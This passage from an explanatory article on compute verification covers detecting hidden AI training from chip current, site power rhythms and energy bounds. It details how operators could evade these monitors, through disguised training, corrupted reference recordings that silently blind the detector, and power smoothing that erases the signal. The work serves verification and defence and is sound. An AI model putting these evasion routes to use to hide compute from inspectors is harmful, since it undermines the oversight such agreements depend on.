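An isolation forest then scores each window by how unusual it is. Each window is a point in a space of 25 dimensions, one per feature. To grow a tree, the program picks a feature at random, picks a random value within that feature's range, and divides the points there. It keeps dividing each part in the same way. A point in a dense cluster takes many splits to separate from its neighbours, while an oddity is soon alone. The forest averages over 500 trees, and the score is

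s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the point and c is the number expected for a typical point. A typical point therefore scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as h falls. With 256 windows per tree, the standard software's usual setting, c is about 10.2.

Kimpson built the trees from 680 windows of declared work, a little under an hour of recordings. New windows are then passed through the trees. A window of text generation ends up deep in a tree among similar windows, whereas a window of training should branch off early.

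The monitor flags a window if its score exceeds a threshold. Windows used to grow the trees would tend to score too low to give a fair threshold, so Kimpson set it using separate recordings from another day, about 14 minutes each of text generation and idling. The threshold is 0.629, the score that 5% of these windows exceed, which corresponds to about 6.9 splits by the formula. The recordings used to grow the trees and those used to set the threshold together form the reference.

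The monitor checks a new, overlapping window every second. It starts an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows and ends the alarm after five unflagged windows in a row.

### Hidden training and false alarms

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under every kind of disguise. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings set aside for testing, in which short periods of training interrupted the declared text generation. The monitor detected all 188 of these episodes, which lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. The median delay between the start of training and the start of the alarm was 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and Kimpson counted these as detected but left them out of the median delay.

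The monitor found all 188 episodes at every setting tested. Kimpson varied the share of reference windows above the threshold from 1% to 10% and, separately, the alarm rule from two windows in three to five in five.

The test is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for less than half an hour, without an alarm, and the test day included no prompt reading. Half an hour is too short to establish a low rate, and Kimpson estimates that the true rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would be a burden at scale, since 1,000 accelerators would produce about 2,700 a day.

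### A classifier on the same chip

Kimpson also fitted classifiers like Gargiulo and Kulp's and set their thresholds by the same rule. The table shows how these classifiers and the signature check performed on the hidden training run that most resembled declared work, and on ordinary text generation.

| Detector | Recordings it learned from | Hidden training flagged | Text generation flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
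| Signature check | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier with examples of other disguises | Declared work, training, disguised training, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
| Classifier without disguises | Declared work, training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier following Gargiulo and Kulp's design | Separate recordings on the same accelerator | 0.6% | 0% |

The first three detectors learned from the declared work on the monitored chip, and all three caught the hidden run. The fourth used the same accelerator and probe but different recordings. It missed almost all of the hidden work and flagged every window of prompt reading. Whether a detector has learned from the declared work therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a signature check or a classifier. Kimpson does not treat the fourth result as a fair ranking of the two approaches, because the workloads in those recordings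 were also designed differently.

The classifier that had seen other disguises also found all 188 episodes on the test day. It raised three false alarms during text generation and none during idling, while the signature check raised none during text generation and one during idling. With so few false alarms, the difference means little. The signature check's main advantage is that it detected episodes about as well without any examples of training.

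### When the reference recordings are wrong

The check depends on the reference, which the verifier records on a machine the operator controls. Even an honest operator may leave something out. Kimpson describes a case in which the operator declares three activities and the inspectors record only one.

If a declared activity is missing from the reference altogether, the fault is easy to notice, and Kimpson calls this a loud failure. When Kimpson used only recordings of text generation as the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can fix it by recording the missing activity.

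A silent failure is more dangerous. It can result from an honest mistake, if an activity appears in the recordings used to set the threshold but not in those used to grow the trees. The activity then looks unusual, and its high scores raise the threshold. In Kimpson's example, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on the test day's declared work, so a verifier would have seen no alarms, as they would hope to with an honest operator.

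Corrupted recordings can have the same effect. If an operator runs training while the verifier is recording the reference, the monitor may accept training as normal. Kimpson simulated this by adding training windows to each of the reference's two parts in turn. In both cases the monitor began to miss hidden training, and no alarm on declared work revealed the problem.

Kimpson compares this to template inspection of nuclear warheads, where inspectors check each warhead against a reference item and the hard part is showing that the reference item is genuine. For an accelerator, the verifier would have to witness the reference recording under conditions in which the operator cannot train. Kimpson's own reference recordings were genuine, so the experiment does not show how to arrange this.

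### Testing the monitor on known training

To detect silent failures, Kimpson proposes giving the monitor work that the verifier knows to be training and checking whether it raises an alarm, a test called a positive control. In the example with the raised threshold, this test exposed the fault immediately, because the working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training windows and the blinded one flagged only 0.17%.

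But a monitor can pass this test and still be unreliable. In one of the trials with a corrupted reference, the monitor flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run closest to declared work. Ordinary training differs so much from the declared work that it exceeds even a threshold that is set too high. Kimpson concludes that the known training must be as similar to the declared work as the hidden training it stands in for.

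So the verifier does need examples of disguised training, but to test the monitor rather than to build it. This is still better than a classifier, because the signature check may catch a disguise the verifier didn't think of, though the verifier can't confirm that in advance.

### How far the result carries

The margin between declared and hidden work was small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score in the closest hidden run was 0.658, which is above the threshold of 0.629 by about two-thirds of a split in the isolation forest. The threshold is uncertain because it is based on two short recordings. When Kimpson resampled them, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, and the top of that range is only slightly below the hidden run's lowest score.

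Kimpson chose the five disguises in advance, whereas a real operator could adjust a disguise after learning how the monitor works. The five did not include the type that had most reduced detection in both earlier studies, by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp. Because the margin is so thin, the 99.9% figure is weak evidence of how the check would perform against a capable state.

It is also uncertain how long a reference stays valid. Text generation looked much the same throughout the five days of recording, and the monitor flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each the first in its run. But when Kimpson built a small reference from about four minutes of a single run, the monitor flagged 29% of text generation from other days and 11% of the rest of the same run. The verifier should therefore record on several days. Idling varied more. An idle chip draws so little current that high-frequency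 interference, which the equipment had no filter to remove, may dominate the recording. Different equipment could shift the threshold.

The experiment was also very small, using one accelerator and one model with 168 million parameters. That is about a fiftieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation of the optimizer update. By the same arithmetic, an update of the small model could take as little as half a millisecond, instead of 23 milliseconds. Training a large model on thousands of accelerators would produce a different signal, with added pauses while the chips exchange gradients. This might make hidden training easier to recognise, but Kimpson did not test it.

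The declared work would also grow. A commercial operator serves many models under changing demand, and the reference would have to cover all of them. One forest can cover several activities, so the verifier does not need a separate detector for each. But the more kinds of signal the reference includes, the fewer others would stand out.

This could be a particular problem if an agreement allows some training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports an experiment with a similar detector, built only from power telemetry recorded while training Llama, Meta's family of language models. The detector rated training of Qwen, Alibaba's family, as similar to Llama training, and rated inference and the training of an image classifier as less similar. This is useful for confirming that a declared training run is one, but it also suggests that once a verifier has accepted one language model's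 training as permitted, a current probe may not detect when the operator trains a different one.

### What an alarm would prove

An alarm from a signature check means that the accelerator did something unlike its declared work, not necessarily that it was training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, Kimpson's monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. A higher score is not stronger evidence of training, because training and non-AI work scored in the same range. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that performed training computations but discarded each update, so no model was trained.

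The consequences of an alarm therefore depend on the agreement. If the operator must declare every workload, a genuine alarm is evidence that it failed to do so, but not yet that it broke a ban on training. Kimpson recommends treating alarms as nuclear inspectors treat anomalies. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA 2022) defines an anomaly as an unusual observable condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material or the misuse of safeguarded items, or another problem that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. The agency first tries to resolve discrepancies in the records, and may find that material is missing only if they have no satisfactory explanation. Refusing inspectors access they are entitled to can also be an anomaly.

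An AI verifier could likewise ask the operator to explain an alarm, and treat a refusal as a separate and perhaps more serious matter. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors would go back to the code and either find a violation or update the signature. But they would need to know what was running at the time, and a program that set off an alarm within three seconds may have stopped long before they arrive. Records such as the snapshots of chip memory in Shavit's scheme could help identify the program.

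The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. The monitor may be failing to detect programs, so it needs regular tests, and even a working monitor can respond only to programs that run while the sensor is recording. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection* illustrates this in a different setting.

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes a detector for tampered chips, trained only on the power draw of untampered chips performing encryption. It detected several kinds of tampering but did no better than chance at detecting a hidden command that never ran during the encryption.

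A matching signal also does not prove that the declared work took place, since a different program that loads the chip in the same way could produce the same current. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes that the declared computation ran and leaves the proof to other methods, such as re-running the computation.

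## A power meter on a whole data centre

A large site would need tens of thousands of board-level probes. A single meter on the cable that feeds a rack or building is much easier to install and guard. It misses the brief drop in power during each optimizer update, but it can detect the rhythm of training iterations, which thousands of chips share. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for this rhythm. On simulated data-centre power data, it found nearly all undisguised training and, after a day of monitoring, most disguised training.

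### From supercomputer jobs to AI loads

Researchers first tried to recognise programs by their power draw on scientific computers. In 2020, Copos and Peisert used the power draw of whole racks to look for abuse of supercomputers, such as cryptocurrency mining. They trained a random forest on legitimate programs, and it reached up to 97% precision (the share of its identifications that were right) and 95% recall (the share of what it was looking for that it found). Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues report these figures in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*. They tried a similar approach on an IBM server in 2021. They put power meters between the server and the wall socket, took 200 readings a second, and ran a standard set of scientific programs ten times each. Their classifier gave each new recording the label of the most similar known recordings. It scored 98% on a combined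 measure of precision and recall for one version of the programs, and 85% for a version that divides the work among processors differently.

In Köhler and colleagues' experiment, the server ran one program at a time, and the classifier had been trained on every program. A data centre runs many jobs at once, and a verifier has no recordings of the programs an operator might hide.

The amount of power an AI server draws is a poor guide to the type of work it is doing. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, tested a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. It drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model with 13 billion parameters, and 7.97 kilowatts in a stress test that only multiplied matrices on the GPUs. When the main processors were stressed as well, the server peaked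 at about 8.5 kilowatts, well below its rated 10.2. Training an image classifier drew 4.68 or 6.26 kilowatts, depending on how many images it processed in each step. The readings were a minute apart, which is too far apart to show individual training steps.

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured power ten times a second on up to 16 servers, each with four H100s. In both of their training tests, the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, as one would expect if the machines were working in step. If the power draw of each of N chips swings by an amount a at the same moment, the total swings by Na, but if the chips fluctuate independently, their ups and downs partly cancel and the total swings by only about a√N. For 10,000 chips, that is 10,000a compared with about 100a. A synchronised rhythm should therefore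 stand out more from unsynchronised work as the cluster gets larger.

There is some evidence from full-sized sites too. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, 2025) gives readings from a large production run, with fluctuations concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz. The electricity company Dominion Energy has measured a 100-megawatt AI training load from the grid side for over a year. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) shows two months of these measurements, with clear components at 0.4 and 0.8 hertz that later vanish abruptly. Such patterns last for days or weeks, until the operator changes how it trains. The 0.4-hertz cycle was strong enough that engineers first mistook it for a stability problem on the grid, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla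 and Yogarathnam, 2026).

So at one real site, at least, the rhythmic power swings from training get through the building's power equipment and reach the grid. But Dominion already knew the site was training models, and nobody tested whether its measurements could distinguish training from inference.

### Why training makes a line and inference does not

A power spectrum shows how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of the training signal from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which developed it to study grid stability. In this model, power is high for 55–80% of each step, while the chips compute, and about 30% lower while they exchange gradients. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, depending on the run.

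If power falls by a fraction D of its peak and stays high for a fraction ρ of each step, the component at the step rate has an amplitude of

a = (2D/π) sin(πρ).

With D = 0.3 and ρ = 2/3, a is about 0.17, so the total rises and falls by around 17% of peak power at a single frequency. Weaker components appear at multiples of that frequency, which probably explains why Dominion recorded a component at 0.8 hertz as well as one at 0.4. A five-minute recording can separate frequencies 1/300 of a hertz apart, so a steady rhythm appears in the spectrum as a tall, narrow line.

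Kimpson and colleagues model text generation as noise spread between 0.1 and 4 hertz, because a server's mix of requests changes at every step, and add short bursts for reading prompts. They deliberately exaggerate the fluctuations by treating the whole site as one big server instead of many independent ones whose fluctuations would partly cancel. Between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, their simulated inference has more total fluctuation than training, but its spectrum has no tall peak. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) similarly reports from industry experience that inference does not produce the repeated site-wide swings that training does.

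The training line is less sharp in practice, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. In the model, the length of a step varies at random by about 10%, which spreads a line at 1 hertz over roughly 0.06 hertz. The centre of the line also moves when training speed changes. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements from real clusters in which overheating chips and congested network links cut training speed by tens of per cent, for tens of seconds to hours. The energy is then spread over many frequencies instead of forming the sharp peak that a single-frequency test is designed to detect.

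### Following the line

Sonar operators have a similar problem when they track the hum of a ship whose engine speed varies, and so do physicists looking for gravitational waves from spinning stars. Both use Viterbi tracking, which efficiently finds the best path through a grid of possibilities. Kimpson and colleagues applied it to data-centre power.

The method cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a hertz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. For each bin k in frame j, the method calculates the contrast

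L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln S̃(j),

where S(k, j) is the strength of the fluctuations in that bin and S̃(j) is the median over all 23 bins in the frame. A bin at the median has a contrast of 0, and one ten times stronger has a contrast of 2.3. Because each frame has its own median, a general rise in power does not look like a line.

A path picks one bin in each frame, k₁, k₂ and so on up to k₃₆. The score of the recording is the score of its best path:

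V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

The first sum adds up the contrast along the path, so paths that stay on bright bins score higher. The second counts how many bins the path moves between consecutive frames, and λ is the penalty for each bin moved. Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1, so moving by one bin is worthwhile only if it adds at least one unit of contrast. Without this penalty, the path could jump to the brightest bin in every frame, and pure noise would score well. The maximum is over all possible paths, and dividing by 36 makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

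Suppose a training line is 20 times as strong as the median, which gives a contrast of 3.0, and drifts by one bin every second frame. The penalty averages about 0.5 per frame, so the path scores about 2.5. In a recording of inference, the best path only connects chance fluctuations. One example scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The computer can find the best of the 23³⁶ (about 10⁴⁹) possible paths without trying them all. For each bin in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, because a worse path to the same bin can't become the better one later. Moving to the next frame then takes 23 × 23 comparisons, and the whole recording takes fewer than 20,000.

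### Detection on simulated power

In the main test, one large training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the comparison case, Kimpson and colleagues replaced the large run with inference and kept the small jobs, so the detector had to find the large run among the weaker lines from the small jobs. They simulated 200 five-minute recordings of each case and set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings without the large run raised an alarm.

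The table shows the share of large training runs that each method detected. Drift is how far the line typically moves from its usual frequency.

| Drift | Viterbi tracking | Search for a peak at a fixed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | not given |

A second fixed-frequency test, which needs the rhythm to stay perfectly regular throughout the recording, never detected more than 3%. Kimpson and colleagues also estimated how well an ideal detector would do if it knew the average spectra of both kinds of recording. Such a detector would find every training run at every level of drift, so the tracker misses very little of what is detectable in this simulation.

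A 1% false-alarm rate means two recordings out of 200, which is a small number to base a threshold on. The true rate at that threshold could plausibly be two or three times as high.

### The slowest meter that works

Detection stays above 90% if the meter takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second.

The first condition follows from the rule that regular readings can represent only frequencies up to half the reading rate. At two readings a second the limit is 1 hertz, and half of the simulated runs cycle faster than that. The tracker still finds them because a fast rhythm sampled too slowly looks like a slower one, so a cycle at 1.3 hertz shows up at 0.7. Many meters filter out fast changes to prevent this, and such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33%.

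Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of a fluctuation at frequency f by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. For a 1-hertz rhythm, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second leaves nothing, because every reading covers exactly one high phase and one low phase. Detection is 94% with half-second averaging and 32% with one-second averaging.

An ordinary billing meter is far too slow, as was the rack metering in Latif and colleagues' experiment. But grid companies already own instruments that are fast enough. Mishra and colleagues' data came from devices that take 30 readings a second.

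### Why a day of evidence is better than five minutes

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window gives an innocent site about three false alarms a day. If the windows are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 6%. A verifier that responded to every alarm would therefore question the operators of about 94% of innocent sites each day.

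The count over a whole day is much more informative. An innocent site would have ten or more flagged windows on fewer than one day in 1,000, while an undisguised training run would have at least 276 a day. Ignoring days with fewer than ten would remove almost all false alarms without missing any undisguised runs.

Disguised training is harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the tracker still flagged at least 95% of windows at 43 of them. The most effective disguise, a variant they tried later, hid 73% of windows. The remaining 27% would still give about 78 flagged windows a day on average, but some runs were much better hidden than others. In 15 of 200 simulated runs, the tracker flagged at most 2% of windows, or about six a day. An innocent site would reach that number about one day in 14.

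To combine windows without fixing the length of observation in advance, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. They calculate

p = (1 + number of permitted windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001

and convert it to a factor, 1/(2√p). A middling window has a p of 0.5 and a factor of 0.7. A window that only 1% of permitted ones would match has a factor of 5, and one that outscores all 5,000 has a factor of 35. The monitor multiplies the factors together as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Two windows with the highest factor are enough, so a very clear training signal could set off the alarm in ten minutes.

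For an innocent site the factor averages about 1, so the product does not tend to grow. By a theorem in probability, the chance of the product ever exceeding 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, there were three false alarms. With 100 innocent sites, judging each window separately would give about 288 false alarms a day, while the combined test would probably give none.

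The next table shows how this test performed on 200 simulated runs under each of the two most effective disguises. It also shows how much extra computing the operator needed to train a model to the same standard.

| Disguise | Windows missed | Extra computing | Caught within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective | 73% | 93% | 44% | 75% | 87% |
| Second | 55% | 267% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

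If disguises slowed training on a large cluster by the same proportions, a 29-day run would take 56 days under the first disguise and 106 under the second. Both slowdowns are far beyond the 20% that Scher and Thiergart thought a state might accept. But the measurements come from a model with 30 million parameters trained on one accelerator, and the slowdowns may be quite different for a large model. Adjusting the training settings already reduced the first disguise's slowdown from 93% to 81%. Kimpson and colleagues also searched only a limited range of disguises, and a state would have the time and motive to look for one that slows training less.

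Under the most effective disguise, 13% of runs escaped detection for a day. Nearly all of these had factors that did not grow on average, so this test would not catch them however long it ran.

### From simulation to a real site

Every detection rate above comes from simulated power. The training half of the model has reasonable support. Ko and Zhu based it on published measurements and report that its output broadly agrees with public recordings and with the experience of data-centre engineers. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real site. The lack of a check matters more for false alarms than for missed training, because the threshold depends entirely on the power draw of permitted work. A real verifier would have to reset the threshold using recordings it knows contain no large training runs, which raises again the problem of trusted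 reference recordings.

Dominion's measurements are encouraging but do not quite match the model. The main rhythm at its 100-megawatt load was 0.4 hertz, which is slower than any of the large training runs in the simulation but within the range that the tracker searches. Mishra and colleagues also found an intermittent process at the same site, with frequencies up to 7 hertz.

### Rhythms that are not training

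The tracker detects a regular schedule, which work other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a looping non-AI program, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a chip's power controller adjusting itself back and forth. They also gave the verifier three more elaborate classifiers, and each labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each of the five loads as training. Better software can't solve this, because no detector that has only the power readings can distinguish two loads that draw power in the same pattern.

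Some of these look-alikes probably exist in ordinary data centres. Wang and colleagues found a regular cycle in servers that handle a fixed number of requests at a time, and bulk document processing could well produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues measured a component between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz on a single A100 accelerator. It came from the card's own power management and should fade in a large cluster, because the controllers of separate cards don't act in step. Physicists who search for gravitational waves list the frequencies that their instruments produce and discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could do the same, but excluding 0.31 to 0.45 hertz would also have excluded the main rhythm of Dominion's training load.

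The grid can also add rhythms. At another data centre, which was not training AI, Mishra and colleagues found lines at every whole number of hertz, because the supply voltage sagged briefly about once a second. Data centres draw more current when the voltage falls, to keep their power constant. A meter that recorded only current might therefore show a line at 1 hertz, in the middle of the range the verifier is checking.

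An innocent rhythm like this would also undermine the day-long test, because the one-in-1,000 guarantee assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. A looping program could set off the alarm in every window for as long as it ran. If an agreement allows training runs below a certain size, the tracker will detect those too, and the verifier would need an estimate of total computing to judge how big a run is.

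### Training out of step, and smoother power

Training might produce no line if the chips don't proceed in common steps. Some methods let each chip update the model without waiting for the others, which somewhat reduces accuracy, and Kimpson and colleagues exclude these methods from their claims. They did simulate one loosely synchronised run, which their three classifiers detected in 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings. Synchronous training is still the norm for large models, but Choukse and colleagues call on designers to develop less synchronous methods, because the power swings of large runs could damage the grid.

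Large turbines and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which they oscillate. A load that rises and falls at one of these frequencies can build up the oscillation until a turbine shaft cracks or equipment disconnects. Some grid companies therefore limit how much a site's load may fluctuate. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, in the south-eastern United States, allows a site no more than 10 megawatts of fluctuation in any narrow band between 0.1 and 5 hertz. By the earlier formula, a 100-megawatt training load with 30% dips would fluctuate by about 17 megawatts at its step rate and would probably break that limit. The limit applies across the whole frequency range that the tracker searches.

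Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to comply:

- Software can give the chips filler work whenever their power drops. This slowed training by less than 5% but wasted energy and made crashes more likely.
- Recent Nvidia chips can enforce a minimum power level themselves. With the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, a simulation showed 10.5% more energy use.
- Batteries or capacitors in each rack can charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks, which wastes little energy but costs more to install.

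Operators have started to use these methods. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes filler software that the company uses on real training jobs, and NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes the energy storage built into its GB300 racks. A verifier can't treat a smooth power draw as a sign of guilt, because the grid company may have demanded it.

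Moderate smoothing may not hurt detection much. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the swing around the step rate, the tracker did about as well as before. Removing 90% or more near the middle of the range reduced detection to between 45% and 63%. In their model, the random fluctuations around the training line have about 1,000 times the power of the meter's noise, or about 30 times its amplitude. Smoothing that shrank everything in the range equally would therefore have to be strong before the meter's noise became the main problem.

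Energy storage can be that strong. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that spreads an 80% drop in power, which would otherwise happen within milliseconds, over 30 seconds or more. If it works roughly like a 30-second average, it would shrink a 1-hertz swing about a hundredfold. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage on this scale, and they accept that enough of it would erase the line from the power measured at the building's supply.

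They propose putting a meter between the storage and the accelerators, where the swings are still present, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either would be simple with one large storage installation beside the building, but Choukse and colleagues conclude that storage is best placed inside each rack, next to the existing power converters. The verifier would then need a meter in every rack, much closer to the operator's chips, and would lose much of the convenience of a single meter at the supply.

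## How much computing a power reading can rule out

The rhythm in a site's power draw can show that a large training run is under way, but not how many operations the run has used so far. Many proposed rules depend on that number, as does the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Because every operation uses energy, a verifier could try to estimate the number of operations from power-meter readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examine this approach in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They found that, in the worst case, a power reading from Nvidia's A100 accelerator cannot rule out more undeclared work than the machine's whole declared capacity.

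### What one operation costs

Kimpson and colleagues describe a machine's power draw as

P = rF + P₀

where P is the power in watts, F is the number of arithmetic operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the overhead, which covers everything the machine draws without computing. Cooling and leakage through idle transistors are both overhead. A GPU that is 10% busy therefore draws more than 10% of its peak power, as *Energy Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of energy use in computers, points out.

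Over a period of time, the formula becomes E = rN + E₀, where E is the total energy, N the number of operations and E₀ the overhead energy. If r and E₀ were fixed, the verifier could subtract one and divide by the other. But r depends on what the chip is doing. The power that goes into switching is roughly αCV²f, and a chip that completes m operations per clock cycle does F = mf of them per second, so

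r = αCV²/m.

The clock rate f cancels out because, at a fixed voltage, a faster clock gives more operations per second but each uses the same energy. In practice, a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and r rises with the square of the voltage. Raising the voltage from 10% below normal to 10% above normal increases r by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

The number format affects r the most, because multiplying 32-bit numbers takes wider circuits than multiplying 8-bit ones, and the chip completes fewer 32-bit multiplications per cycle. The values of the numbers and the distance to the memory that holds them also affect r.

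To measure these effects, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. The table shows how much each factor changes the energy per operation when the others stay the same.

| What varies | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Voltage | about 1.5 (estimated, not measured) |
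| Location of the data | 1.04 |

The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, about 25 times as much. Location would probably matter more in programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory.

Earlier work supports the figure for the effect of values on power draw. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* that an A100's power draw could vary by up to 67% when only the numbers in the matrices changed. The job with the higher power draw also ran about 4% slower, so it used about 1.74 times as much energy per operation.

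Different data can even change how long a job takes. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that a matrix multiplication on Nvidia's newer B300 took 39% less time when all the weights were zero than when they were random. This was a single run and they did not establish the cause, but it suggests that chip-hours, the other rough measure of computing, are also inexact.

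A computation that gives a higher power reading can still use less energy if it finishes sooner. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two ways of multiplying 32-bit matrices on Nvidia's GB200. Combining 16-bit multiplications drew more power than using the chip's 32-bit circuits, but took less than half the time. For large matrices, the 16-bit method was about 40% more power-efficient on average.

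### One megajoule

Suppose the verifier knows that an A100 did nothing but 16-bit matrix multiplication and used one megajoule, a little under 0.3 kilowatt-hours. In this format, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the data. The number of operations was therefore somewhere between

10⁶ ÷ (2.19 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷

and

10⁶ ÷ (1.10 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁷.

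The two answers differ by a factor of two, and a more accurate meter would not narrow the gap. If the verifier did not know the number format, the range would be about 5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸.

Baker and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2025. They proposed multiplying power by the chip's efficiency at each moment and adding up the results, but warned that the verifier might get only a "menu of options", with one count of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running a finished one. They also thought the error could be small for any given workload. Two small experiments suggest they were right.

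### Counting operations when the operator cooperates

One researcher ran both experiments in 2026, fitting a version of the formula to training programs with known operation counts and then using it to estimate the counts of other programs. For the first, the researcher used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small Nvidia GPU, and read power and memory activity from the board's own sensors. The 21 training programs differed in the size and shape of the language model. The researcher fitted the formula to 14 of them, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for 200 random divisions. The estimates were off by 4.5% on average, though in 59% of the divisions at least one was off by more than 10%.

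The second experiment used two linked V100s, an older data-centre accelerator, and 88 training programs. The formula now included the traffic between the two chips. Its median error was 15.1%, which fell to 12.9% using only power readings. A small neural network that used all the readings had the lowest median error, 10.4%.

These errors are small enough to be useful. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would be hard to enforce against a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵, but a run ten times over the limit would be obvious. However, the programs in each experiment were similar. They all trained the same general type of language model on random text, in a single number format, and kept the GPUs at least 80% busy. These similarities kept r nearly constant, and its value came from fitting the formula to known programs. The median error of 10.4% therefore shows that energy per operation varied little among these programs.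 It does not show how much r could differ in a program that someone had chosen in order to change it.

The researcher also tested the V100 estimators on programs designed to mislead them. The most effective set raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low, so the true count was 1.7 times the estimate. The person who designed these programs had also built the estimators and tried only a few kinds of program, so a determined operator might cause larger errors.

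### The largest amount a reading cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues calculate an upper limit on undeclared computing rather than a best estimate. The operator declares a number of operations, and the verifier works out how many more the machine could have performed without making the energy reading look wrong. The hidden-compute bound, β, is that maximum divided by the number of operations the machine could have performed in the same time at full speed in the declared number format.

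The calculation favours the verifier by assuming that the power meter is perfect and secure and that the declared work really happened. It counts every operation the chip executes, including any recomputation of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe.

The verifier can calculate the most energy that the declared work and overhead could have used, and has grounds for an alarm only if the reading is higher. But the same declared work might have used much less. The verifier therefore cannot rule out that the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals powered undeclared operations. Dividing that difference by the lowest possible energy per undeclared operation gives the largest number of extra operations it could have powered.

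There is also a limit on time. If the declared work needs at least 42% of the machine's time, undeclared work can have at most the other 58%. β is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit:

β = min [ h(r₂ − r₁)/q + ΔP₀/(qF₀), (1 − h)γ ]

Here h is the declared work as a fraction of the machine's capacity, r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation, and q is the lowest energy per undeclared operation. ΔP₀ is the range of the overhead, F₀ is the machine's peak speed in the declared format, and γ is the ratio of its peak speed in the undeclared format to F₀. As h grows, the energy limit rises, because there is more declared work whose energy use is uncertain, but the time limit falls. The worst case for the verifier is the value of h at which the two limits are equal.

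### Measurements on the A100

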